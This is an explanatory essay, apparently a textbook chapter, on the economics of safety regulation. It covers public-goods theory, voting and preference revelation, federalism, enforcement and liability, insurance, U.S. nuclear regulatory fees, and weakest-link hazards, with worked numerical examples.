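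The economist Howard Bowen found that majority voting works when people pay equal shares and their valuations are spread symmetrically around the middle. Bergstrom (1979), in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, thought such symmetry unlikely in a community with a lopsided distribution of incomes. A few very rich residents pull the average income above the median. If willingness to pay for safety rises with income, the average valuation will probably exceed the median too, and voters will choose too lax a standard. Bergstrom proposed combining majority voting with taxes that depend on income and other things a government can observe.

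### Lindahl prices and honest answers

The three residents disagree under equal shares because they pay the same price for something they value differently. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person a different price. Hindriks and Myles describe it as a process of adjustment. The government announces how it will split the cost, and everyone says how much of the good they want on those terms. If the answers differ, the government changes the shares and asks again.

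The government would start with a price of $3 a tonne for each person, then raise Alice's and lower Ben's and Carol's until Alice paid $6.50, Ben $2.50 and Carol nothing. These prices add up to the $9 cost of a tonne, and each equals what that person would pay per tonne for slightly more than 5.5 tonnes. At these prices, Alice and Ben both want exactly 5.5 tonnes, and Carol has no objection to that amount.

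But the prices depend on what people say. If Ben claims that he doesn't care about the chemical at all, the government will remove only 3.5 tonnes and charge Alice $8.50 a tonne, Carol 50 cents and Ben nothing. Ben's net gain rises from $15.125 to $21.875, but the three people's combined net gain falls by $4.125. Samuelson foresaw that people would benefit from pretending to want less of a public good than they do. He wrote that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017).

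People can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose the shares are fixed at $3 each and the government uses the residents' answers only to decide how strict to be. Alice, who wants 9 tonnes removed at that price, can get that amount by claiming she would pay 18 − s. So a company that expects to pay for a standard will tend to understate its value, while a resident who expects someone else to pay will tend to overstate it.

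Economists have designed schemes under which people do best by answering honestly. One is the Clarke tax, which charges people for the harm their answers do to others, but only when their answers change the decision. Suppose the three are deciding whether to adopt the 5.5-tonne standard with equal shares. If they answer honestly, Alice and Ben report gains of $34.375 and $12.375, and Carol reports a loss of $8.50. The total is positive, so the standard passes and nobody pays the tax. Carol could block it by claiming a loss of $100. She would avoid her $8.50 loss but owe $46.75 in tax, the amount Alice and Ben would lose.

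Hindriks and Myles accept that such schemes work in theory but say they are complex to carry out. They add that many people may be honest anyway, and that house prices and other market data can reveal what people would pay, so nobody has to ask them. *The Theory of Incentive Mechanisms and the Samuelson Critique* is more supportive of Samuelson. Its abstract concludes that public goods are harder than private ones to supply efficiently by voluntary means when there are many people and the scheme can't rely on assumptions about what they believe about one another. A valley of 300,000 people probably meets both conditions.

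### Efficient versus agreed by all

The Clarke tax would stop Carol from lying, but it would not compensate her. Under the efficient standard with equal shares, she pays $16.50 for protection worth $8 to her, so she loses $8.50 although the group gains $38.25. Economists still call the result efficient, because no change could make one of the three better off without making another worse off. Alice could pay Carol $8.50 and still be well ahead, but efficiency requires only that such a payment be possible.

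Whether everyone agrees to a standard depends on what will happen if they don't. If the alternative is no protection, all three gain from Lindahl prices and have reason to agree to them. But if the alternative is voluntary purchase, Ben would vote against Lindahl prices, because Alice would pay for everything under voluntary purchase and he would gain $19.50 instead of $15.125.

Samuelson knew that efficiency could not settle who should pay. According to *The Economist as Social Physician*, Hammond's history of Samuelson's work on public goods, many different distributions of income satisfy the efficiency conditions, and choosing the best of them requires an ethical judgement that Samuelson did not consider a scientific task for economists. The distribution can also change the efficient level of safety. The example keeps that level at 5.5 however the bill is split, but in reality people who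 become poorer are usually willing to pay less for safety, so the sum of what everyone would pay depends on who has the money. Julius Margolis objected in 1955 that Samuelson had avoided the central problem by assuming that somebody settles the ethical question before the economist starts work.

That objection matters for a hazardous plant. If its neighbours are poor, their low willingness to pay may justify a laxer standard than a rich suburb would get. An efficient standard can therefore be unfair both by charging Carol for safety she doesn't want and by giving people less safety because they can't afford more.

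Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that the simple form of the condition holds when the taxes that pay for a public good do not distort people's choices. Real taxes usually distort them, for instance by discouraging work, and the $9 would then leave out part of the cost.

### Town, state or nation

Suppose a second town has a plant similar to the one in Alice's town and three residents who would each pay 6 − s. The Samuelson condition gives a standard of 3 tonnes there. If a national government had to impose one standard on both towns, the best choice would be 4 tonnes, which is too lax for Alice's town and too strict for the other. Together the towns would be $3.75 worse off than with separate standards.

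This reasoning underlies the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. If a public good benefits only the place that supplies it, and central provision saves no money, letting each place choose its own efficient level is at least as good as any uniform level. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes a trade-off between the inefficient uniformity of central provision and the spillovers that local governments ignore.

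Suppose now that every tonne removed in one town is also worth $3 to the other. The towns would still choose 5.5 and 3, because neither counts its neighbour's benefit, and this would cost them $3.75 compared with the ideal. The best uniform standard would cost them $5.40, so local control is still better. If the spillover is worth $4 a tonne, local control costs about $6.67 and the best uniform standard about $6.02, so a national standard is better. Which is better depends on how much of the benefit crosses the border and how much the towns differ.

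Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, sorts pollution into three cases on this basis:

- Some emissions do the same damage wherever they come from, as carbon dioxide does, so the central authority must set the overall level. For carbon dioxide that authority would have to be global.
- Other pollution stays within one area, as contaminated local drinking water mostly does, and the area's own government can set the standard.
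- Most pollution harms its own area and some of its neighbours. Oates favours some central intervention here but denies that it should generally take the form of one uniform standard.

By the same test, West Virginia could have set the limit on how much methyl isocyanate the plant at Institute stored, while rules on pathogens that spread easily would need to be global.

American law has not followed this logic consistently. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set national air quality standards, and two years later it told the states to set their own standards for water. Drinking water has also had national limits, though it seems better suited to local control. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates discusses a national limit on arsenic in drinking water that may have made sense for large water districts but was wasteful for small ones, which had fewer people to share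 the cost.

Revesz (1997) argues in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* that a national government would need "a staggering amount of information" to write a different standard for every town, which is why federal rules are generally uniform. He nevertheless sees a good reason to study hazards centrally, because states gain little by each working out separately how poisonous a chemical is.

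If towns choose different standards, people can also choose between towns. The economist Charles Tiebout suggested in 1956 that people move to places whose taxes and services suit them. Carol could move to a town with a laxer standard and lower costs, and her move would reveal her preference without a survey. But moving is expensive, and Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* quotes a deeper objection from Musgrave, that moving creates something like a market between communities, but each community must still decide what its members will get. Moving also can't protect anyone from a hazard that threatens every town.

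### The race to the bottom

Companies can move too, so a town that wants jobs may offer a chemical company a lax standard, and its neighbour may then offer a laxer one. Both could end up with less safety than their residents want, even if no pollution crosses the border. This race-to-the-bottom argument became one of the main justifications for federal environmental law in the United States.

Revesz attacked the race-to-the-bottom argument in 1992 and restated his case in 1997. He starts by comparing states to shops that compete to sell industry the right to locate there. People usually think competition between sellers is good. A state that sells this right for too little in return harms its own residents, so it has a reason not to.

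He then turns to a model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which towns compete for investment by choosing a tax on capital and an environmental standard. More investment raises wages but makes the air dirtier. Each town tightens its standard until the residents' willingness to pay for slightly cleaner air equals the wages they would lose. In the model, that standard is best for the country as well as for the town, so competition does no harm.

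The model depends on strong assumptions. Each town must be too small to affect the national market for capital, must not try to outmanoeuvre its neighbours, and must be able to tax residents and firms for the services each receives. Oates himself shows that if a town can tax only capital, a stricter standard drives away both investment and the tax revenue that pays for schools, so the town has a reason to be too lax.

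Revesz accepts that competition among states can sometimes produce lax standards, for example when a company has enough market power to extract one from a state. But he replies that it can also produce overly strict standards, because a state with market power may be able to impose them. If so, the federal government would sometimes need to set a maximum instead of a minimum. He adds that federal minimums would not end the competition, because states that can't compete on pollution could compete by cutting taxes and public services or by relaxing other rules.

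This last reply seems weaker for very dangerous technologies. If a federal rule makes states compete on road maintenance instead of reactor safety, the country may well be better off, especially if an accident would harm people in other states. Revesz might agree, since he considers harm across state lines a compelling reason for federal regulation, but he argues that federal law dealt with it badly. The Clean Air Act's standards applied to air quality near the ground, so a state could meet them by letting its factories build taller smokestacks, which sent the pollution to other states. The number of stacks over 500 feet tall in the United States rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

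We can't tell from theory alone how common the race to the bottom between states is. In the late 1990s, Oates wrote in *Thinking about Environmental Federalism* that there was little systematic evidence for it, but added that the existing studies did not really answer the question. On this evidence, harm that crosses borders is a better reason for national safety standards than competition between states, though competition is still a possible reason.

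### A fixed standard or a tax

Whoever sets the level must also choose how to reach it. A government could order the plant to remove 5.5 tonnes, or tax every tonne the plant keeps and let the company decide how many to remove. If the government knew all the costs and benefits, it could achieve the same result either way. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the government doesn't know the costs.

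Under a fixed standard, the government controls the level of safety but not the cost. Under a tax, the company removes stock until a further tonne would cost more than the tax, so the government limits the cost per tonne but doesn't control the level of safety. Each approach makes a different mistake when costs turn out higher or lower than expected. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the tax is

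Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about marginal cost, C″ is how quickly marginal cost rises as the standard gets stricter, and B″ is how quickly marginal benefit changes, which is negative because marginal benefit falls. The tax is better if marginal cost changes faster than marginal benefit, and the fixed standard is better if it changes more slowly. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the choice unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the costs.

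The Institute-style plant is an extreme case because every tonne costs the same to remove. Suppose the government expects this cost to be $9 a tonne, but it turns out to be $11. The efficient level of removal is then 4.5 tonnes, so a fixed standard of 5.5 is a little too strict and wastes $1. With a tax of $9 a tonne, the company would pay the tax and remove nothing, and the community would lose the whole $28.25 it could have gained. If the cost turns out to be $7, the company will remove its entire stock under the same tax.

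Now suppose that around 5.5 tonnes the marginal cost rises by $4 with each extra tonne, and is again $2 higher than the government expected. The efficient level is about 5.17 tonnes. A $9 tax leads the company to remove 5 tonnes, which is closer to the efficient level than the 5.5 tonnes required by the fixed standard.

Under the formula, fixed standards are better for hazards with a threshold. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Setting a price for flights would be the cheapest way to hire them, but if too few turned up the result would be a disaster. He thought it was not worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such cases. A reactor's containment building is similar if a slightly weaker one would fail completely. A tax is better for a pollutant that does about the same harm with every extra kilogram. It also has an advantage when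 many companies have different costs, because those that can cut pollution cheaply will cut more.

The formula is an approximation for small uncertainties, and it compares only one fixed standard with one fixed tax rate. Weitzman acknowledged that more complicated instruments could do better than either. He also left out enforcement, which may matter more in practice. Regulators can easily check whether an open-pit mine has installed a required technology, for instance, but they struggle to measure how much pollution seeps from it into the ground. A government also can't tax a risk too small to observe, though it can tax tonnes of MIC. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the analysis to several governments whose pollution affects one another. When their uncertainties are independent, each government does best for itself by applying the original rule to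 its own costs and benefits.

### When voters misjudge the risk

This assumes that people know how much danger they are in. If Alice, Ben and Carol each think the chemical is half as dangerous as it is, they will offer half as much to have it removed. Ben will then vote for 2 tonnes instead of 5, and his choice will win again. The efficient level is still 5.5 tonnes, and the three will gain $24 from their standard instead of $38.

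In *Public protection against misperceived risks*, Pauly, Kunreuther and Vaupel (1984) used models to ask why democracies often reject worthwhile safety laws. Suppose a device costs $5 and would prevent a $1,000 loss in an accident. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100, the device prevents $10 of losses on average. But people who think the chance is 1 in 500 will value it at only $2, so they won't buy it, and they won't vote to make it compulsory for the same reason.

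People who underestimate a risk may still vote for compensation. If the government promises to pay victims after an accident and to tax everyone for the cost, they will underestimate the benefit and the tax together, so the deal will look fair to them. It also protects them from a large loss. The economists saw American disaster relief as an example. By 1972 only 3,000 of 21,000 eligible communities had joined the subsidised National Flood Insurance Program, yet Congress repeatedly voted for disaster relief.

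They also suggested giving people the safety device and charging only those who had an accident. In the example, the charge would be $500, which covers the cost of all the devices because 1 person in 100 pays it. Even people who underestimate the risk should accept this, since they would pay only if the device had just saved them $1,000. For airbags, however, the charge would have been more than $25,000.

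The models become more complicated when people differ in whether they need or want a safety device. Some would buy it without a law, some don't need it, as people who never ride a motorcycle don't need a helmet, and the rest would refuse it. If the refusers are a majority and others gain little from their protection, a law requiring it won't pass. The more people misjudge the risk, the more good the law would do and the less likely it is to pass. Conversely, people who don't ride motorcycles may vote for a helmet law that costs riders more than it is worth, because they share in the benefit and pay none of the cost.

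These results depend on voters being confident in their mistaken beliefs and getting the standard they want. Pauly and colleagues admit that voters who know they are ignorant may prefer to let an expert agency decide. The agency could then set the efficient standard, if it wants to.

### What regulators aim at

Public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, gives reasons to doubt that governments will set safety standards at the efficient level. Officials have careers and budgets to protect, legislators want votes, and companies want profits. None of them has much reason to add up what everyone would pay for a stricter standard and stop tightening it where the sum equals the cost.

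Viscusi observes that statutes tend to give agencies narrow goals, such as clean air, with little regard to cost, and that the resulting rules often cost far more per life saved than people would spend to reduce their own risks. Regulation can also go from too lax to too strict. American asbestos rules were lax for years, although the danger was great and could have been reduced cheaply. After a wave of lawsuits, agencies tightened the rules repeatedly, and some observers think they went too far.

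Olson's logic of collective action suggests that standards will usually be too lax. Each of the millions of people who breathe the air has a small stake in a rule about it, while a few companies have a large stake and can afford lobbyists. But Revesz points out that companies sometimes ask for strict rules to keep out new competitors. He also doubts that moving decisions from the states to the federal government solves the problem, since the same companies can lobby in Washington. Lobbying may also affect the choice between a tax and a standard. Weitzman noted that if an agency sets the tax while the legislature sets the standard, the tax will be more flexible but may be more vulnerable to special interests.

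The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks an agency will set the efficient standard simply because safety is a public good. The Samuelson condition itself still holds, and critics who call a rule too strict or too lax need some such benchmark. Lévêque (2014), in *Does nuclear safety need to be regulated?*, concludes that a government should intervene only if the defects of its intervention are smaller than those of the market. That test could easily rule out a standard for ladders, but the market does much worse with reactors, so even a standard far from the efficient level may be better than none.

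## Paying for and enforcing standards

A standard protects nobody if companies ignore it, and the deterrence that makes them comply is also largely a public good. The same free-riding that made the standard necessary can therefore leave it unenforced.

### Free-riding on enforcement

Olson's remedy for free-riding was to compel people to contribute or reward them separately for doing so. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, objects that Olson neglected to ask why anyone would supply the reward or the punishment. The 16 residents who sued Bayer, for example, took on work that each of them could reasonably have left to someone else.

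Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Price (2002) notes that it reappears at each new level of punishment. If the residents agreed to shun any neighbour who didn't contribute to the lawsuit, someone would have to do the shunning, and someone else would have to shun anyone who didn't take part.

But enforcing a rule can be much easier than obeying it. A resident who would never pay for a safer tank might spend ten minutes reporting a leak, and Oliver shows that it can be rational to punish others even when it isn't rational to contribute oneself. In a theoretical study, *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that cooperation in enforcing rules was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following them. Hypocrisy can therefore be useful, because a plant manager who cuts corners on safety may still support inspections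 of everyone else's plant.

Oliver also found that rewards cost the most when they succeed, because everyone who cooperates must be paid, while punishments cost little when everyone believes the threat, because few people then have to be punished. This is a good reason to fine companies that break a safety rule instead of paying a bonus to those that follow it, although inspectors must be paid under either system.

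Most countries leave enforcement to the state, which can tax people to pay for it. *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2019) argues that this still leaves a free-rider problem, because citizens have to watch the state. Following the news and voting take time, and one person's effort hardly affects the result. But this is a much smaller contribution than funding the state voluntarily. Few people would choose to give the government a third of their earnings, but a majority might spend an hour voting for a government that collects it from everyone. The paper calls this the leverage effect, and participants in its experiment kept up such engagement when it cost them little.

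### Detection and penalties

A company deciding whether to break a rule can compare what it would save with what it would expect to lose. If p is the chance that an inspector catches it, f is the fine and g is the gain from the violation, it will comply when

p × f > g

If leaving out a sprinkler system saves $1 million and an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the fine must be more than $10 million to deter this. This calculation simplifies a rule from the essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) by ignoring attitudes to risk. In the full version, people commit an offence if they expect more satisfaction from it than from other uses of their time and money.

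Becker's main question was how much enforcement a society should pay for. He added up three losses:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences. D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of punishing them. For a fine, b is about zero, because the treasury receives what the offender pays. For prison, b is greater than one, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings.

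If offenders care only about the chance of detection multiplied by the fine (p × f), a government can halve the number of inspections, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. It can keep doing this, so the cheapest policy would combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous fine.

Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, distinguish the fixed costs of enforcement from those that rise with the number of violators. Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm, inspectors catch one violator in ten, and prosecuting each one caught costs $500,000. A fine of $10 million would make violators pay for the harm on average, and another $500,000 would cover the prosecution. Rent on the inspectors' office is a fixed cost, so it doesn't directly change the best fine, but it affects how high a chance of detection is worth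 paying for.

Enormous fines have several drawbacks. Juries may refuse to convict when the penalty seems out of proportion. A company facing a larger fine also has more reason to bribe an official. And offenders may not treat the chance and size of a penalty as interchangeable. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in American states, which found that the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment. Companies may respond differently from these offenders, but they can't pay more than they have either.

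### When a company can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when an accident could do more harm than the company responsible could pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A person with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 bill the same as a $30,000 one, since either would take everything.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets can save $40 million by skipping a safety control. Without the control, there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the control is worth $60 million more than it costs. But the company can lose only its $2 billion, so its expected liability is $20 million, and it saves money on average by skipping the control.

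Now suppose the government inspects the company with a probability of 10 percent and fines it $200 million if the control is missing. The expected fine is $20 million. Together with the expected liability, this comes to $40 million, exactly what the company saves, so a slightly larger fine will persuade it to install the control. (If the fine and any later damages come out of the same $2 billion, the fine has to exceed about $202 million.)

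Becker's way of saving money, which is to inspect less often and raise fines, soon stops working here because a fine can't take more than the company's assets. With a 1 percent chance of inspection, even a fine that took all of them would fall just short of deterring the company. At that rate or lower, the government has to pay for more inspections or use another kind of penalty, such as prison for the managers.

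For simplicity, the example assumes that the company cares only about its average gains and losses, knows the probabilities and has no insurance. It also assumes that the control works perfectly, that any accident does the full $10 billion of harm, and that victims always sue and win. Inspectors never overlook a missing control or fine a company that has one. They also don't order violators to install the control, though such orders would make skipping it less attractive. Real victims may not be able to prove who harmed them, in which case liability would deter the company even less.

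The example also assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care, and Shavell shows that this gives a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the $40 million control only halves the risk, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It is still worth installing because it prevents $50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, installing it would cut the company's expected payout by half a percent of its assets, so the company would install it only if it had more than $8 billion. Under a negligence rule, installing it would free the company from liability altogether, so the company would need only more than $4 billion. The company with $2 billion would not install it under either rule.

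### Liability or regulation

Regulation can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, so it works even on a company with few assets. But Shavell notes that the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and that a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it may still cause. An electricity company might therefore build a nuclear plant that wouldn't be worth building if the company had to cover the expected cost of accidents.

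Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, doubt that inability to pay damages explains most regulation, since governments often regulate large corporations that have plenty of money and access to insurance. Their alternative explanation is that courts make mistakes. Suppose a nuclear plant has a safe design and a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $10 billion, for an expected harm of $10 million that extra precautions wouldn't reduce. The plant is worth $30 million to the country, but only $4 million of that goes to its owner. If a court would wrongly find the owner negligent after half of such accidents, the owner's expected damages are $5 million, so even an owner rich enough to pay them won't build the plant. A regulator who certified the design as safe in advance could remove the owner's fear of being wrongly found negligent.

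The US Supreme Court has ruled differently for different products on whether a company that followed the regulations is immune from lawsuits. In 2008 it decided that approval by the Food and Drug Administration protected the makers of medical devices from liability, and in 2009 that such approval did not protect the makers of drugs. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, full immunity is best if the activity is worth having even when unsafe companies take no precautions. Otherwise, courts should still award damages against companies that complied, but reduce the amount.

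The model applies to activities that benefit the public more than they benefit the company. Many hazardous technologies fit this description, but the companies also impose risks they don't pay for. If a regulator might approve an unsafe plant by mistake, and an accident there could do $10 billion of harm, immunity from liability would remove one of the owner's few reasons to fix a danger the regulator missed. For such plants, the case for combining regulation and liability is stronger than the case for either alone.

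### Insurance as regulation

A government could also make the company buy insurance for the full $10 billion. The company wouldn't want to, because four-fifths of the cover would be for damages it could never pay anyway. But if the insurer can see whether the control is in place, it will charge about $100 million without the control and almost nothing with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. The company will then spend $40 million on the control to save about $100 million in premiums.

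Shavell's result reverses if the insurer can't see what the company does. The premium is then the same whether or not the company installs the control, so insurance removes even the weak incentive the company had when its own $2 billion was at stake.

| Arrangement | Expected cost if the company skips the control | Cost if it installs the control | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $2 billion in assets | $20 million | $40 million | Skips it |
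| Strict liability, $10 billion in assets | $100 million | $40 million | Installs it |
| $2 billion in assets, with a 10% chance of a $210 million fine | About $41 million | $40 million | Installs it |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can see the control | $100 million | $40 million | Installs it |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can't see the control | $100 million | $140 million | Skips it |

An insurer can check for a physical device fairly easily, but it may struggle to judge how well a company trains its operators. At Institute, for example, an insurer could have counted the tanks but might not have learned that operators were bypassing a safety interlock.

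A government might instead require companies to have a minimum amount of money before they start operating. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) warns that such requirements can keep out companies that ought to operate. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A company willing to pay the $100,000 should be able to run the plant, but a requirement to hold $2 million could exclude it.

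Insurance can make companies more or less safe, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Companies are less careful when someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. Some have done these things well, but others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

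Trout concludes that insurance can improve safety most where accidents are catastrophic and harm people other than a company's customers. Market pressure already restrains companies that endanger their own customers, but not those that endanger their neighbours, and managers may be too optimistic about rare disasters. For frontier AI, Trout recommends requiring developers to buy catastrophe insurance from a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, which would not have to cut its prices to compete. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through a company it owns alone, because the only money at stake would still be the developer's own.

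Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. The proposal depends on whether the insurer can price a kind of disaster that has never happened and has enough money to pay for one. If the insurer can't pay, requiring a developer to buy insurance only replaces one judgment-proof company with another.

### Taxes or industry fees

Governments can pay for inspectors and standards from general taxes or from fees on the industry. Two principles of fairness apply to this choice. Under the benefit principle, people pay for a public good according to what they gain from it, as Alice, Ben and Carol did under Lindahl prices. At Institute, residents close to the tank would therefore pay most of the bill. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a hazard pays for controlling it, so Bayer would pay.

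The polluter-pays principle seems fairer to people who lived in the area before the plant arrived. It also reduces demand for dangerous products by raising their price. Companies may pass part of the fee on to customers, but those customers are at least buying the product that creates the risk. But to discourage the danger properly, a fee would have to reflect the expected harm. A fee that covers only the cost of inspections can be much smaller, and may be the same for a careful company and a careless one.

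Paying from taxes also adds the cost of the distortions that taxes cause. Schwartzstein and Shleifer cite an estimate of about $0.25 for every $1 raised. An inspector paid from taxes therefore has to prevent at least $1.25 of harm for every dollar spent. Suppose one more inspector would cost $200,000 a year and prevent $240,000 of harm. With the distortions, the total cost would be $250,000, so the inspector would not be worth hiring.

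This pushes the best policy towards fewer inspections and larger fines, especially as revenue from fines can replace some taxes, but the effect hardly matters for a catastrophic hazard. In the earlier example, installing the control is worth $60 million to society, and it takes a 10 percent chance of inspection to make the company install it, so the programme is worthwhile as long as each inspection costs less than $600 million. The cost of taxation lowers that limit to $480 million, still far more than any inspection is likely to cost.

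Industry fees avoid the losses from general taxation but can cause losses of their own. For instance, a high fee for reviewing a new reactor design may discourage a company from proposing one that is safer than the reactors already running.

### How the United States pays for nuclear regulation

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover as close to 100 percent of its budget as practicable from the companies it regulates, excluding the cost of certain activities. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), its budget this year is $971.5 million, of which $818.8 million must come from fees. If taxpayers paid that amount instead, the losses from taxation would be about $205 million at $0.25 per dollar, although the fees probably cause some losses too.

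The NRC bills companies for work on their own applications and inspections, which should bring in $188.2 million. It collects the remaining $630.6 million through annual fees. The annual fee for each of the country's 95 operating reactors is $5.554 million, plus $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel and closed reactors.

The hourly bills resemble payment for a private service, while the annual fees cover shared costs such as research. The shared costs don't fall much when a reactor closes. If one of the 95 reactors shut and the total stayed the same, each of the others would owe about $59,000 more. This year the Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the list of operating reactors, which held down the fee increase for the rest.

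The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) standard hourly rate will rise from $318 to $337 under the new rule, mainly because many staff have left. The NRC divides its salaries and overheads by the hours its staff spend directly on regulation, and those hours fell faster than the costs. Companies applying to build advanced reactors will pay $154 an hour, because Congress excluded most overheads from their rate. One defence of this discount is that reviewing a new kind of reactor produces knowledge that helps with later applications, so the first applicant shouldn't have to pay for all of it.

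Taxpayers cover most of the $152.6 million in excluded activities. These include $19.4 million of support costs left out of the discounted rate, $14.4 million for general homeland security work and $13.7 million for exempting non-profit educational institutions from fees. Excluding an activity makes sense when its benefits extend well beyond the companies that would otherwise pay. Some exclusions look more like subsidies, such as the $20.6 million for promoting international nuclear exports and innovation.

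### Capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Fees seem to make capture more likely, because the regulator's money comes from the industry. If most reactors closed, the NRC would have few companies left to charge, so its staff may have a reason to keep the industry healthy. Companies also see the cost of every hour of inspection on their bills, while the residents it protects see nothing comparable. Companies will therefore probably complain about thorough inspections more often than residents complain about hasty ones.

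How a government sets the fees matters more than who pays them. Congress decides the NRC's budget, and the NRC calculates fees to match. A reactor owner can't lawfully withhold its $5.554 million fee because it dislikes an inspector's findings. It can lobby Congress for a smaller NRC budget, but it could also do that if taxpayers paid instead. An agency that set its own fees and kept the money would be tempted to carry out unnecessary inspections.

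The latest rule gives companies more protection from the cost of slow reviews. Following an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, the NRC will set fixed caps on its fees for requested work that ends in a final safety evaluation. The caps take effect on 17 August 2026, and the NRC expects them to make costs more predictable and its staff more efficient. If a difficult review reaches the cap, further work will need other funding. Otherwise, staff will be under pressure to finish before they have answered every safety question, which could favour the applicant even if nobody at the NRC intends it.

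Private inspection carries a greater risk of capture when companies can choose their inspectors. A company inspected by its insurer may be able to switch to a more lenient insurer, whereas a reactor owner can't switch from the NRC to another regulator.

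## When one failure harms everyone: the theory of catastrophic hazards

At Institute, one company controlled the tank, so the neighbours' safety depended on that company. Other hazards have several sources. If ten laboratories in ten countries study the same dangerous pathogen, an escape from any of them could harm everyone, including the staff of the other nine. How strict a standard should be, and which operators it most needs to bind, then depends on how their precautions combine.

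### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good need not add up, although economists had long assumed they did. He imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the wall is a weakest-link good, meaning that only the smallest contribution counts. The measurement of infants that led to safer cribs was close to a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts, because a second, worse study would have added nothing.

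Economists call the way contributions combine an aggregation rule. If gᵢ is what person i contributes and G is the amount everyone receives, the three rules are:

- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Weakest link: G = the smallest of g₁, g₂, …, gₙ
- Best shot: G = the largest of g₁, g₂, …, gₙ

Cornes and Hartley note in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (2007) that the economist Hal Varian applied this approach to the reliability of systems. In Varian's model, each party pays for its own effort and benefits from the reliability of the whole system. How much effort each party makes depends on the aggregation rule.

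Suppose two companies, North and South, rely on a system with a 16 percent chance of failing this year. A failure would cost North $90 million and South $40 million. Each layer of protection costs $1 million and halves the remaining risk. The first layer is worth $7.2 million to North and $3.2 million to South, and each further layer is worth half as much as the one before. If each company had to protect the system alone, North would buy three layers and South would buy two.

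| Rule | What the companies do on their own | Remaining risk | What would be best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | North buys three layers, South none | 2% | Four layers in total, leaving 1% |
| Weakest link | Both buy none, both buy one or both buy two | 16%, 8% or 4% | Three layers each, leaving 2% |
| Best shot | North buys three and South none, or South buys two and North none | 2% or 4% | Four layers at one company, leaving 1% |

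Each outcome in the second column is an equilibrium, meaning neither company can do better by changing its own choice. Under the sum rule, South free-rides on North, as Ben and Carol did on Alice. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free-ride, because a layer at North is useless unless South has one too. But South won't buy a third layer, which is worth only $0.8 million to it, so South's preference limits the safety of both companies. Under the best-shot rule, North might free-ride on South. If South already has two layers, North would have to buy three of its own to improve on them, and the improvement is worth only $1.8 million to it.

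Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more. If North and South were identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium would be efficient, because each would choose the level that was best for both.

The companies might not reach the best equilibrium, though, because if each expects the other to do nothing, both will do nothing. Hirshleifer thought people would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, but Cornes and Hartley report that experiments have not supported this. Cornes and Hartley also studied softer versions of the rule, in which everyone's effort counts, but extra effort by the person doing least counts most. Each version has only one equilibrium, and as the rule gets closer to a strict weakest link, that equilibrium usually doesn't approach the best one.

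North could instead pay South to buy the third layer. Any payment between $0.2 million and $0.8 million would leave both better off.

### Sorting global public goods

The economist Scott Barrett organised *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book on global public goods, partly around these rules. Its categories of single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts correspond to the best-shot, weakest-link and sum rules. Barrett adds mutual restraint, where countries agree on what not to do, and coordination, where they agree on a common standard. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives examples and explains why the categories call for different policies.

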